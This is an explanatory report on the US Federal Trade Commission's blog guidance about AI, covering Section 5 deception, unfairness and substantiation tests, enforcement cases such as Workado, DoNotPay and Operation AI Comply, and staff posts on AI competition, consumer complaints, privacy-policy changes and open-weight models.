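# The US Federal Trade Commission's blog posts on AI: what they say, how they were enforced and which still stand

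## The two FTC blogs and the legal weight of a post

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers and competition. A small group of commissioners heads it and decides by vote, while a staff of lawyers, economists and technologists investigates companies and prepares cases. Much of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) rests on laws that Congress passed decades before chatbots went on sale. FTC staff have written posts on two blogs to tell companies how those laws apply to AI products. The Business Blog gives companies legal guidance in plain language. The agency's technologists explain technical and market questions on the Technology Blog.

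Posts on either blog are staff guidance, meaning advice from FTC employees that binds neither companies nor the commissioners. Anyone who wants to use a post has to check the law it is based on, which for AI products is usually Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Section 5 and its two tests

Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, along with unfair methods of competition. Deception and unfairness are separate violations.

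Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about a material point. A point is material if it probably affects what people buy or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was misled.

The FTC's April 2021 post on the Business Blog gives the example of a developer that promises employers "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from a screening tool, but built the tool on data that lacked racial or gender diversity. An employer could reasonably believe the promise and may well buy the tool because of it. The developer's duty to be truthful covers business customers too.

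The commissioners judge an advertisement by its overall impression, so small print may not correct a misleading headline. They generally do not act against puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, but this exemption is narrow. In 1978 the Commission refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertising for a television antenna, because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other inflated claims.

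Conduct can be unfair even without a false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that the FTC alleged led to false accusations of shoplifting, including against children. *The FTC is on the Front Lines of AI Innovation & Regulation* (FTC, 2025), a summary of the agency's AI work up to January 2025, lists the resulting ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology. A false accusation of theft is a real injury, and customers can do very little to avoid a camera's mistake.

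The FTC could change its deception test more easily than its unfairness test. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute, so the FTC cannot drop any part of it. The deception test comes from a letter that the FTC's chairman sent to a House committee, with two commissioners dissenting. A later Commission could rewrite the letter, but not the court decisions it drew on.

### Evidence before the claim

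Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have for a factual claim before making it. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasoned that buyers assume a seller has a reasonable basis for a factual claim and would rely on the claim less if they knew otherwise. A company without that basis therefore breaks Section 5 even if its claim later turns out to be true.

The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement doesn't mention specific support, the commissioners consider the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

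Suppose a company advertises that its app spots skin cancer from a photograph as reliably as a dermatologist. A wrong answer could lead to a death, and medicine has established ways of testing diagnostic tools, so the company would need strong evidence by the day the advertisement first ran. A trial that ended a month later would not undo the breach, though it might help the company avoid a lawsuit. The commissioners wrote that suing is often inappropriate once later evidence has proved a claim true, and that such evidence can also justify a narrower order, but they kept discretion over both decisions.

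### Who writes the posts

The Business Blog's AI posts come from the consumer protection side of the agency. In February 2023, Michael Atleson started a series on the blog called "AI and Your Business" with a post on keeping AI claims in check. Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* identifies him as an attorney in the Division of Advertising Practices.

The Technology Blog is older than the Office of Technology, which now runs it. In 2022, FTC technologists used the blog to warn companies about Log4j, a software security vulnerability, and to explain why companies should disclose data breaches properly. The FTC created the office in February 2023 and gave it the blog. The FTC (2023) announced that the commissioners had approved the office by a vote of four to none. Stephanie Nguyen, the chief technologist, became its head.

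Nguyen explained the purpose in the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*. In the 1930s, when false advertising had spread to radio, the agency set up a special board to study broadcast transcripts. Staff asked sellers for samples and formulas, and consulted scientists at other federal agencies. Nguyen argued that technology is now involved in too many of the FTC's matters for the agency to bring in experts one case at a time. Nguyen told PopSci, for *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, that about 12 hires would roughly double the number of in-house technologists. Tejas Narechania of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology told the same magazine that without its own experts, the agency has to rely on information from the companies it is supposed to be scrutinising.

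Enforcement was the office's top priority. Technologists help the lawyers plan how to investigate a product, review the data and documents a company hands over, and design remedies that will work, such as requiring a company to publish and follow a schedule for deleting customer data. Nguyen's example for AI was analyzing the claims about a product to find out whether it was snake oil. The office also advises on studies and policy, and it uses the blog to inform the public. By January 2025, according to the FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025), its experts were working directly with attorneys in both the consumer protection and competition bureaus.

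The two blogs should be read differently, because a Business Blog post typically applies a legal test to something a company might do, while a Technology Blog post may only explain how a technology works or where a market could go wrong. The July 2024 Technology Blog post on open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters are public) is mostly this kind of explanation.

### What binds whom

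The posts link to documents with very different legal force. The table ranks them using the FTC's (2025) overview of its enforcement powers.

| Document | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as Section 5 | Congress | Most companies; banks and common carriers are among the exceptions | An FTC complaint, then an order or injunction |
| Trade regulation rule | The commissioners, after a public procedure | Everyone who does what the rule covers | Civil penalties for each violation, if the company knew or should have known |
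| Consent order | The commissioners and one company, by settlement | The company that signed | Civil penalties for each violation |
| Policy statement | The commissioners, by vote | No company | Nothing directly |
| Staff post | FTC employees | Nobody | Nothing directly |

The statute has the highest authority, but breaching a rule or an order usually has harsher consequences, because a first breach of Section 5 alone generally brings no civil penalty. Rules are slow to make because the commissioners must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with limited cross-examination. The rule banning fake reviews matters to AI companies because it covers reviews that AI writes.

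A company that settles with the FTC through a consent order admits no liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. Competitors can learn from the order what the agency objected to, but it puts no new duty on them. Unlike a settlement, a fully litigated case can lead to penalties for other companies. If the Commission rules a practice unfair or deceptive after a contested hearing and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from companies that knew of the ruling and continued the practice.

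Policy statements carry less legal weight because they interpret the law without adding to it. The FTC states in its index of Commission guidance that the documents listed there are advisory and lack the force of law.

A staff post carries even less weight. Under the agency's procedural rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, the Commission will not pursue a company for acting on advice it requested from the Commission itself, provided that the company disclosed all the facts, relied on the advice in good faith and stops promptly once the Commission withdraws its approval. Advice from staff does not give this protection, and the Commission may rescind it and, where appropriate, bring a case. A company that only read a blog post can hardly be better protected than one that asked staff about its own circumstances.

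The posts are still worth reading, partly because the people who write them work alongside the people who bring the cases. The National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence* says that FTC guidance "tends to preview its enforcement agenda". Operation AI Comply, the 2024 sweep against deceptive AI claims, gives this some support, since it followed a year and a half of posts on the same theme. A company that ignores the posts also risks becoming the test case. In *FTC Issues New Guidance Warning That Bias in Artificial Intelligence Could Create Potential Liability*, lawyers at K&L Gates (2021) thought that a Supreme Court ruling had cast doubt on how far the FTC could enforce its AI guidance. They still advised companies to take it seriously because of the risk of injunctions, bad press and legal bills.

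The better reason, though, is that the duty described in a post usually exists independently of it. A company that makes an unsupported claim of the kind the blog warned about gets into trouble for the claim, not for ignoring the blog, and would have done so had the post never appeared. For the same reason, the reported removals of posts in 2025 did not by themselves change the law.

### From fairness to marketing claims

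The Business Blog's AI guidance began with a concern about biased algorithms and later became well known for a different one. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Smith, 2020), published on 8 April 2020, starts with a health algorithm that was meant to direct care to the sickest patients but favoured healthier white patients over sicker black ones. Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, asked companies to be transparent about automated tools, explain their decisions, make them fair, test their models and hold themselves accountable.

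Most of the firm law in Smith's post comes from two credit statutes of the 1970s. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects a tenant because of an AI-generated score from a background-check company must send the tenant a notice, and the tenant can see and correct the underlying information. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that bases credit decisions on postcodes could face a challenge if those decisions disproportionately harm particular ethnic groups. Smith also cited RealPage, which matched housing applicants to criminal records and paid a $3 million penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate.

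Outside those statutes, the verbs are weaker. Lenders "must" give specific reasons for refusing credit, whereas a company using AI for other decisions should "consider" how it would explain them. In any staff post, that change often means the text has moved from legal requirements to advice.

A year later, on 19 April 2021, Elisa Jillson's post *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI* extended the point about discrimination well beyond lending. Smith had tied discrimination mainly to the credit and civil rights statutes, but Jillson wrote that Section 5 itself would cover the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. If a model picks out likely customers by race, religion or sex, and the result is digital redlining (shutting protected groups out of an offer), the FTC could challenge the model as unfair. Jillson summarized the test by saying that a practice is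 unfair if it does more harm than good. That is looser than the statute, which excludes injuries that consumers could reasonably have avoided, and Jillson gave the full wording a few lines later.

The 2021 post also urged companies to test for discrimination before launch and periodically afterwards, to publish independent audits, and to consider opening their data or source code to outsiders. Jillson cited Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about their control over the feature, and the proposed order required the company to delete both the improperly obtained data and the resulting models.

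*FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, linked the post partly to the priorities of Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chairwoman, who had often spoken about discriminatory algorithms. That is a reason for caution with any post, because new leadership may change what the agency emphasises without any change in the statute.

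The 2023 series shifted the emphasis to marketing. In the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, Atleson noted that the earlier guidance had "focused on fairness and equity" and turned to a more basic problem, that some products sold as AI might not work as advertised. Bias remained on the list of risks, and Atleson pointed out that Jillson's hiring example had already warned about overselling. But a false performance claim fits the tests for deception and substantiation directly, so the agency doesn't need to prove discrimination or weigh harms against benefits. The agency has brought cases of this kind since the days of radio.

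In its January 2025 summary, which covers the period from June 2021, the FTC described "AI and Your Business" as a series of "clear and unequivocal messages" from its staff to industry that consumer protection law has no AI exception. The wording attributes the messages to the staff, not the commissioners. The summary's opening chart sorts the agency's AI work into enforcement actions, rules and research, and lists the posts from both blogs under research.

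## Checking an AI marketing claim against the Business Blog and the cases

A check of an AI advertisement can start with the four questions in the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, published on 27 February 2023. Atleson asked marketers whether they were exaggerating what the product can do, whether they were promising that it beats a non-AI product, whether they knew its risks, and whether it used AI at all. The post says little about what makes a good answer. Later cases help, but they ended in settlements, so most of their facts are FTC allegations that no court has tested at trial.

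### Does the claim exaggerate what the product can do?

Under Atleson's test, a performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support or if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if it cites a real test result, if the company tested its product on the wrong material.

Workado made roughly that mistake when it advertised its tool for detecting whether a person or a chatbot had written a text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model could accurately classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, its accuracy was about 53%. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* by the consumer watchdog Truth in Advertising, the model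 had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built the model or checked whether it was accurate on customers' texts.

Suppose an editor runs 1,000 articles through such a detector, 800 written by people and 200 by chatbots. A detector that is 98% accurate on both kinds catches 196 of the chatbot articles and wrongly flags 16 of the human ones, so about one flag in thirteen is false. At 53% accuracy on both kinds, it catches 106 chatbot articles and wrongly flags 376 human ones. Chatbots then wrote 22% of the flagged articles, compared with 20% of all the articles, so the editor has learned almost nothing from the flags and may have wrongly accused the people who wrote the other 376.

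The 53% calculation assumes that the detector does equally badly on human writing, but the FTC's notice gives the figure only for AI-generated text. Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is fair only if false alarms were about as common as correct flags. A detector that caught 53% of chatbot articles and almost never flagged human writing would have some use. The advertisement would still be false, because the detector would miss 94 of the 200 chatbot articles, compared with 4 at the advertised accuracy.

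To support the 98% claim, Workado would have needed to complete a test before the advertisement ran, using the kinds of text its customers submit and including output from the chatbots it named and plenty of human writing. It should also have reported separately how often the detector missed chatbot text and how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A larger test also gives a more precise estimate. If a detector gets 98 texts right out of 100, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%. With 980 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 97% to 99%.

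The FTC has not set a numerical standard. Its order requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard for AI performance claims as still developing. The firm expected companies to need information about how a model was trained as well as how it was tested.

In July 2023 the Business Blog ran "Watching the detectives", a post about suspicious marketing claims for tools that spot AI-generated content. Three months later, according to the complaint that Truth in Advertising quotes, Workado's website said its detector was trained on blogs and Wikipedia, a claim the FTC called false.

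The final order, which the law firm Hudson Cook dates to 21 August 2025, requires no payment. Workado must have evidence for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and email its customers about the settlement. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the letter the FTC drafted for this, in which Workado tells customers that the FTC says the company had no proof. Each later violation of the order could cost Workado up to $53,088.

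### Does the claim promise to beat a non-AI product?

Atleson wrote that a company should not make a comparison without adequate proof. The obvious proof is a test in which the AI product and its rival do the same tasks and qualified people mark the results without knowing which product produced each one.

DoNotPay had no such evidence. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC's (2024) description of the complaint, told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's and retained no attorneys. DoNotPay claimed to equal a lawyer rather than outperform one, but the same test would settle both claims. Practising lawyers could have graded some of its documents mixed with ones that human lawyers had drafted for similar clients.

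DoNotPay also claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. It is hard to imagine what evidence could have supported that claim.

### Does the company know the product's risks?

This question is about how a company behaves, so a truthful advertisement isn't enough. Atleson expected companies to know the reasonably foreseeable risks of an AI product before putting it on the market. They could not plead that the technology was a black box, or blame an outside developer if the product failed. The FTC charged Workado, for example, over a model that somebody else had built.

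A company can answer the question with records of what it tested, what went wrong and what it changed. In *The Luring Test* (May 2023), Atleson added that the assessment should cover foreseeable later uses of a tool, training for staff and contractors, and monitoring after release. The post also advised AI companies against firing their ethics staff, since the cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC later asked how they had managed risk.

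Rite Aid's use of facial recognition is the standard example of failure, and Atleson called the case instructive in *Succor Borne Every Minute* (June 2024). The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology without reasonable safeguards, though the company was not selling AI. A retailer in the same position would want to know how often the system misidentifies people in its own stores before letting guards act on an alert.

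### Does the product use AI at all?

A company with a real AI product can easily show the model at work and what it contributes. Atleson warned that FTC technologists could look inside a product to see whether it matched the advertising, and that using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product. If a shoe company's designers ask a chatbot for ideas, for example, its shoes are still not AI-powered.

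Cox Media Group, a radio and television company, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". It supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through smart devices and aim local advertisements at the people talking. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

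The companies also told customers that consumers had opted in to the listening, on the grounds that people accept terms of service when they install apps. The FTC said that accepting those terms was not consent, and that collecting voice data on this basis would itself have violated Section 5. Cox therefore could not have fixed its advertising problem by building the product it had described.

MindSift and 1010 Digital Works faced an extra charge of giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, because they had supplied sales pitches and marketing materials. That charge is relevant to companies that build AI tools for others to sell under their own names. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, a total of $930,000 that the FTC intends for Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) announced the final orders on 27 August 2026, after a 2–0 vote reported by The Desk (2026),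 a media news site.

### Operation AI Comply

The FTC announced this sweep of five actions on 25 September 2024, though it had already filed one of them in June. One action was against DoNotPay and another was against Rytr, whose writing tool generated customer reviews. The Rytr action was the only one that split the commissioners, by three votes to two. The other three were against companies that sold online shops.

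The shop schemes worked similarly. Customers paid a company to set up a store on a platform such as Amazon, and the company promised large profits, supposedly with AI doing much of the work. Ascend Ecom charged tens of thousands of dollars for the store, made customers spend tens of thousands more on stock, and promised five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC put consumers' losses at $25 million or more, and alleged that Ascend threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from customers who left bad reviews.

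Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for as much as $35,000. It advertised earnings of $10,000 a month without evidence, according to the FTC. FBA Machine began in 2021 as Passive Scaling. When customers demanded refunds and sued, its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, renamed it and began advertising "AI-powered" tools for pricing products. The FTC put customers' losses at more than $15.9 million.

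Ensor (2024) wrote in *Operation AI Comply*, the Business Blog's post on the day of the announcement, that such sellers should have concrete data showing that the result they promise is typical for their customers. If a seller has set up 400 stores and twelve of them make $10,000 a month, the seller cannot present that income as what a buyer should expect.

DoNotPay and the three shop schemes all settled:

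| Company | Sum in the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | The FTC made its order final in January 2025. DoNotPay must notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | $9,786,124, partly suspended | A court entered the order on 8 May 2025, according to the FTC. It bans the company and its owner from selling business opportunities. |
| Ascend Ecom | $25 million, partly suspended | The operators accepted the same kind of ban in a settlement with the FTC. |
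| FBA Machine | $15.7 million, partly suspended | The FTC filed a settlement in federal court with the same kind of ban on the company and Rozenfeld. |

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved Ascend's settlement on 11 August 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend CapVentures Inc*, 2025).

Customers will get back less than the large sums in the table. In all three shop cases, the FTC suspended part of the judgment because the defendants could not pay it. They hand over what they have, which at Ecommerce Empire Builders included rental properties and luxury watches, and owe the rest only if they lied about their finances. The ban is probably the heavier penalty for an operator who wants to stay in the trade.

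### Cases under Andrew Ferguson

The FTC kept bringing cases about AI claims after Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. As a commissioner, he had voted for every action in the sweep except the one against Rytr. In March 2025 the FTC sued Click Profit, another seller of online shops, which, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, had promoted an "AI supercomputer". Click Profit's operators later accepted a permanent ban from the industry. The Workado case followed in April.

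In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold its services and licences to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company made false claims about what buyers would earn and how well its services worked, and failed to honour its refund guarantees. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges it Misled* (2026) dates the settlement to 24 March 2026. The proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, of which they will pay $50,000.

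The Cox orders of August 2026 add to a steady run of cases under the new leadership. These are conventional cases in which a seller misled its own customers about performance, earnings, refunds or consent. A change of chairman is unlikely to protect a company from that kind of charge.

### Chatbots that exploit trust

*The Luring Test* and *Succor Borne Every Minute* address the harder problem of chatbots that can harm users even when their advertising is true. In *The Luring Test*, published in May 2023, Atleson gave two reasons why people trust chatbots too much. One is automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine because it seems neutral. The other is human-like design, such as calling itself "I" and using emojis. A company could use that trust to steer people into bad decisions about money, health or housing. Atleson wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads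 people to act against their own goals.

The 2024 post applied this to bots sold as companions, therapists or stand-ins for dead relatives. Atleson told companies not to use a customer's attachment to a bot to sell more services, or to have the bot plead with a customer who tries to cancel. Under both posts, companies should clearly label paid content in a chatbot's answers. A company can check these points by reading what its bot writes when a user tries to leave, and by looking for unlabeled advertisements.

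The legal support is weaker here than for false claims. Atleson relied on earlier cases about designs that trick people, for instance into making in-game purchases or not cancelling a service. I think extending those cases to emotional attachment is reasonable, but it goes beyond what they covered.

*AI companion bots* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that on 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over detailed information about their companion chatbots, including how they advertise them and keep users safe. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without alleging that a company broke the law.

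### Would the FTC have sued without the posts?

Lawyers often present the posts as early warnings of the cases. When the FTC sued Automators, an online-shop scheme, in August 2023, the law firm Mintz (2023) wrote that the agency had signalled in *Keep your AI claims in check* that it was willing to act. The post came before the lawsuit, but that doesn't show that it made any difference to the case.

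The charges rest on laws that predate the blog posts. The FTC's notice on Workado relies on Section 5 and cites no blog post. For the three shop schemes in the sweep, Ensor listed the FTC Act, the Business Opportunity Rule (which requires sellers of such schemes to make certain disclosures) and the Consumer Review Fairness Act (which protects honest customer reviews). Some of the conduct also predates the posts, since Ascend and FBA Machine's predecessor were both operating in 2021, two years before Atleson's series began. Ensor called the shop schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies" and told advertisers that the same old principles applied.

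One way to test the link between the posts and the cases is to imagine each advertisement without the AI. Ascend's promise of five-figure monthly income would be just as false if it had credited a team of human buyers, and the FTC would very likely have sued anyway. For cases like that, the Business Opportunity Rule is a better guide than anything in the AI series. Workado's claim depends on the AI, as do most of DoNotPay's. The posts are a useful forecast for products like these, and "Watching the detectives" singled out Workado's type of product almost two years before the FTC announced its case. Even in the Workado case, the FTC needed only the 98% claim and the lack of evidence for it.

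## What the Office of Technology's posts say about data, harm and open-weight models

The Business Blog's AI posts mostly concern what sellers tell customers, while the FTC's technologists wrote more about how companies build AI and who controls the materials they need. Five of the technologists' posts on the Technology Blog, published between June 2023 and January 2025, cover most of these topics. The posts on terms of service and consumer harm come close to legal guidance. The others are more useful for understanding a market.

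### Who controls the ingredients

The FTC's Office of Technology and Bureau of Competition wrote *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, which the law firm Vinson & Elkins dates to 29 June 2023 in *Generating Scrutiny*. Staff asked whether a few firms could dominate generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video) by controlling what everyone else needs to make it.

They first explained how a company builds such a system. A developer pre-trains a base model on a very large body of material. The model can then complete a sentence about where a family is taking its pet goat with a word such as "park", "vet" or "farm". Next, someone fine-tunes the model for a particular job, such as answering questions. One company may do both steps, or two may split them. This matters for competition because a small firm that cannot afford pre-training can still build a product if another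 company lets it use a base model.

Reuters lists the inputs that staff identified: large datasets, skilled engineers and researchers, and computing power, including specialised chips. Staff argued that a firm controlling any of these could use it to hold rivals back. For example, a cloud company that rents chips to AI start-ups and also sells its own chatbot would have a motive to give the start-ups worse terms. If other industries come to depend on generative AI, that firm's influence would extend to them too.

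Staff described what firms could do and did not accuse any firm of doing it. Some later figures make the point about computing power plausible. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), put Meta's expected spending on AI chips at over $7 billion for 2024 alone. It compared this with the $2.6 billion requested over six years for a national AI research resource, meant to serve academics and others without such budgets.

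Owning a lot of chips is not illegal, and neither are most exclusive contracts. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that exclusive deals often stimulate competition and raise concerns when they let one firm control a critical input. A company about to sign one for data or computing power therefore has reason to check whether its rivals could still get enough elsewhere. A start-up that wants to complain to the FTC can use the list of inputs to explain exactly what it cannot get.

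### What a year of complaints can show

For the FTC's *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* (2023), staff members Simon Fondrie-Teitler and Amritha Jayanti searched Consumer Sentinel, the agency's complaints database. They found thousands of concerns about AI from the previous year, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Law firms date the post to 3 October 2023, but the FTC's archive lists it under September.

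Staff sorted the concerns by stage. Some were about how companies build AI, including their use of copyrighted work and personal data such as voice recordings. Others were about AI's effects on the people who deal with it, including bias and poor customer service. The rest were about how people use AI, chiefly for scams and other malicious purposes.

The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that staff did not investigate whether the complaints matched real AI products or practices. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, obtained AI complaints from the database that ranged from shoddy service to claims that chatbots had joked about sexually assaulting children. FedScoop had not verified them either.

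The number of complaints would not show how common a problem is even if every complaint were accurate. A tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved, and someone fooled by a good voice clone does not realize it was AI, so these people do not file complaints about AI. But someone annoyed by an ordinary phone menu may wrongly blame AI. Complaints also tend to rise when a subject is in the news, as AI was throughout 2023. A policymaker can use the post to decide what to investigate, but not to rank the harms by size.

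Companies can use it more directly by checking whether their own customers raise the same problems. For example, a firm that has replaced its help desk with a chatbot could count how many people ask for a human and never reach one.

The copyright complaints call for more caution. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) connected them to an earlier FTC warning that a company may break Section 5 if it fails to disclose that it trained a model on copyrighted material. An artist's objection to such training is a reason to examine the practice, but it doesn't show that the failure to disclose it misled buyers.

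### Changing the terms after collecting the data

The February 2024 post is the easiest of the five to apply. The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reproduces its text, which starts from the saying that data is the new oil. According to the post, AI developers always want more data, and their own users are often the most convenient source. But many developers have promised those users privacy, and the easy way around that promise is to rewrite the privacy policy and hope that nobody notices.

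Staff warned that changing a policy in this way may be unfair or deceptive. It can be deceptive because people handed over their data relying on a promise that the company then broke. The unfairness argument is that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Someone who uploaded ten years of family photographs under the old policy cannot undo that choice, and leaving the service may not help much if the company has already trained a model on the pictures.

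The rule is much older than generative AI. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) notes that staff cited two earlier cases, the first of which the FTC settled in 2004. For AI training, the firm reads the rule as requiring a company to get consent before it applies a new policy to data it already holds.

For example, if a note-taking app promised in 2022 to use customers' notes only to provide the service, it should ask each customer before training a model on those notes and leave out the notes of anyone who does not agree. It has more freedom with notes written after a prominent announcement of new terms, since customers can then choose what to write. Adding a paragraph deep in the policy would not protect it in either case. The company also needs to keep old versions of its policy and record which one applied when it collected each piece of data,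 so that it knows whom to ask.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the warning late, pointing to an update Google had made in July 2023. The complaint about timing is fair, but companies had a duty to keep their privacy promises before the post.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added a competition argument that July. She argued that large companies gain the most from quietly taking users' data because they have more users, while smaller competitors have fewer ways to collect any. On this view, a broken privacy promise also helps a dominant firm keep control of data, one of the inputs staff worried about in 2023.

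### Why "open-weight" and not "open source"

*On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, which Office of Technology staff published on 10 July 2024, is about developers who let the public download their models' weights. A foundation model is one that other people can adapt to many uses. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking its developer.

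Many people call these models open source, a software term that usually means anyone may read, change and share the code with few restrictions. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, told founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator that this definition "does not translate neatly to AI". The FTC therefore called them "open-weights" models, meaning only that the weights are public.

"Open-weight" is narrower and more accurate than "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licences and were released without their training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A business that hears "open source" may assume it can use such a model however it likes, and discover the restrictions only after building a product on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still makes the same distinction, because most public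 releases leave out the training data and process.

### The case for open weights

FTC staff saw benefits in open-weight models for competition, cost and privacy. Their evidence for the first two was largely an analogy with open-source software. In a passage that the NTIA quotes, they wrote that the history of such software "provides a vision of the value that could result" from open-weight models, including more innovation and consumer choice and lower costs. Khan gave the example of Linux, a free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN.

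The analogy holds for cost. The NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. A start-up that downloads a capable model avoids that kind of expense, though it still has to pay for the computers that run the model. Khan argued that the start-up also gains some independence. The owner of a closed model can raise the price or cut off access, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working and the start-up can move it to another cloud provider.

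The analogy is weaker for competition, because a programmer can write useful software on a laptop but nobody can train a leading AI model on one. The NTIA expected open weights to make the market for AI applications more competitive but to have little effect on competition among the companies that build the most advanced models. It also saw a risk that many new products would give an impression of competition while a few firms still held most of the computing power and talent. Open weights therefore help with only part of the problem that staff described in 2023, because they give small firms a base model to fine-tune but not the chips they need.

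The privacy benefit depends on where the model runs. Some open-weight models are small enough for a laptop or phone, and staff pointed out that people can then use them without sending data to someone else's server. For example, a clinic could summarise patients' notes on its own machines. If it used the same model through an outside company's website, it would be sending the notes to that company, just as it would with a closed model.

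### Misuse and the limits of a release

Staff admitted that lower costs and barriers also help people who want to use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses". Khan said people were already using it to defraud consumers with cloned voices and to make sexually explicit images of real people, including children.

This is hard to fix because nobody can recall the weights. The NTIA explains that a developer who releases them cannot withdraw access or moderate what users do, and that people can go on sharing copies after a website takes the original down. That weakens one of the FTC's remedies, because an order to delete a model, like the one against Everalbum, would leave downloaded copies of an open-weight model in use.

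Khan raised two more problems, both about developers. One is a licence that makes the weights public but stops anyone from using them to compete. The other is "open first, closed later", in which a company attracts developers with openness and shuts them out once it dominates. Khan compared this to Facebook, which the FTC accused of letting outsiders build apps and later restricting those that challenged it. The comparison is imperfect, because Facebook could cut off an app immediately, while a company cannot take back weights it has released. But the company can keep its next model closed, and the field moves so fast that a start-up left with last year's model may soon be in trouble anyway.

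A business choosing an open-weight model should check whether the licence limits competing products, estimate the cost of running the model, and consider how it would cope if the developer stopped releasing such models. It also has to supply its own safeguards against misuse, since it may be the only one able to.

### Existing law or new rules

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, welcomed the post at an FTC open meeting on 1 August 2024 (*Comments of Andy Jung*, 2024). Jung praised the agency for celebrating open-weight models instead of stigmatising them. In Jung's summary, such models "enable" innovation and competition, though FTC staff had written more cautiously of value that "could result".

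Jung mainly argued that the FTC should police harmful uses with its existing powers over deception and unfairness, which Jung thought better than a new law such as California's SB 1047. Jung, who opposed that bill, said it would create a state agency to license open-weight models and severely punish entrepreneurs whose models other people misused. The bill actually covered the most expensive models, open or closed, and required safety plans from their developers, not licences. The worry about liability was still reasonable, because developers can't control what strangers do with downloaded weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

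The comparison is less useful than it looks because Section 5 and SB 1047 have different purposes. The FTC can sue a company that uses a cloned voice to cheat customers, if it can find the company. SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, and a consumer protection lawsuit afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention. Someone could sensibly support the FTC's approach to scams and still want a separate law for catastrophes, or think SB 1047 was a bad version of such a law.

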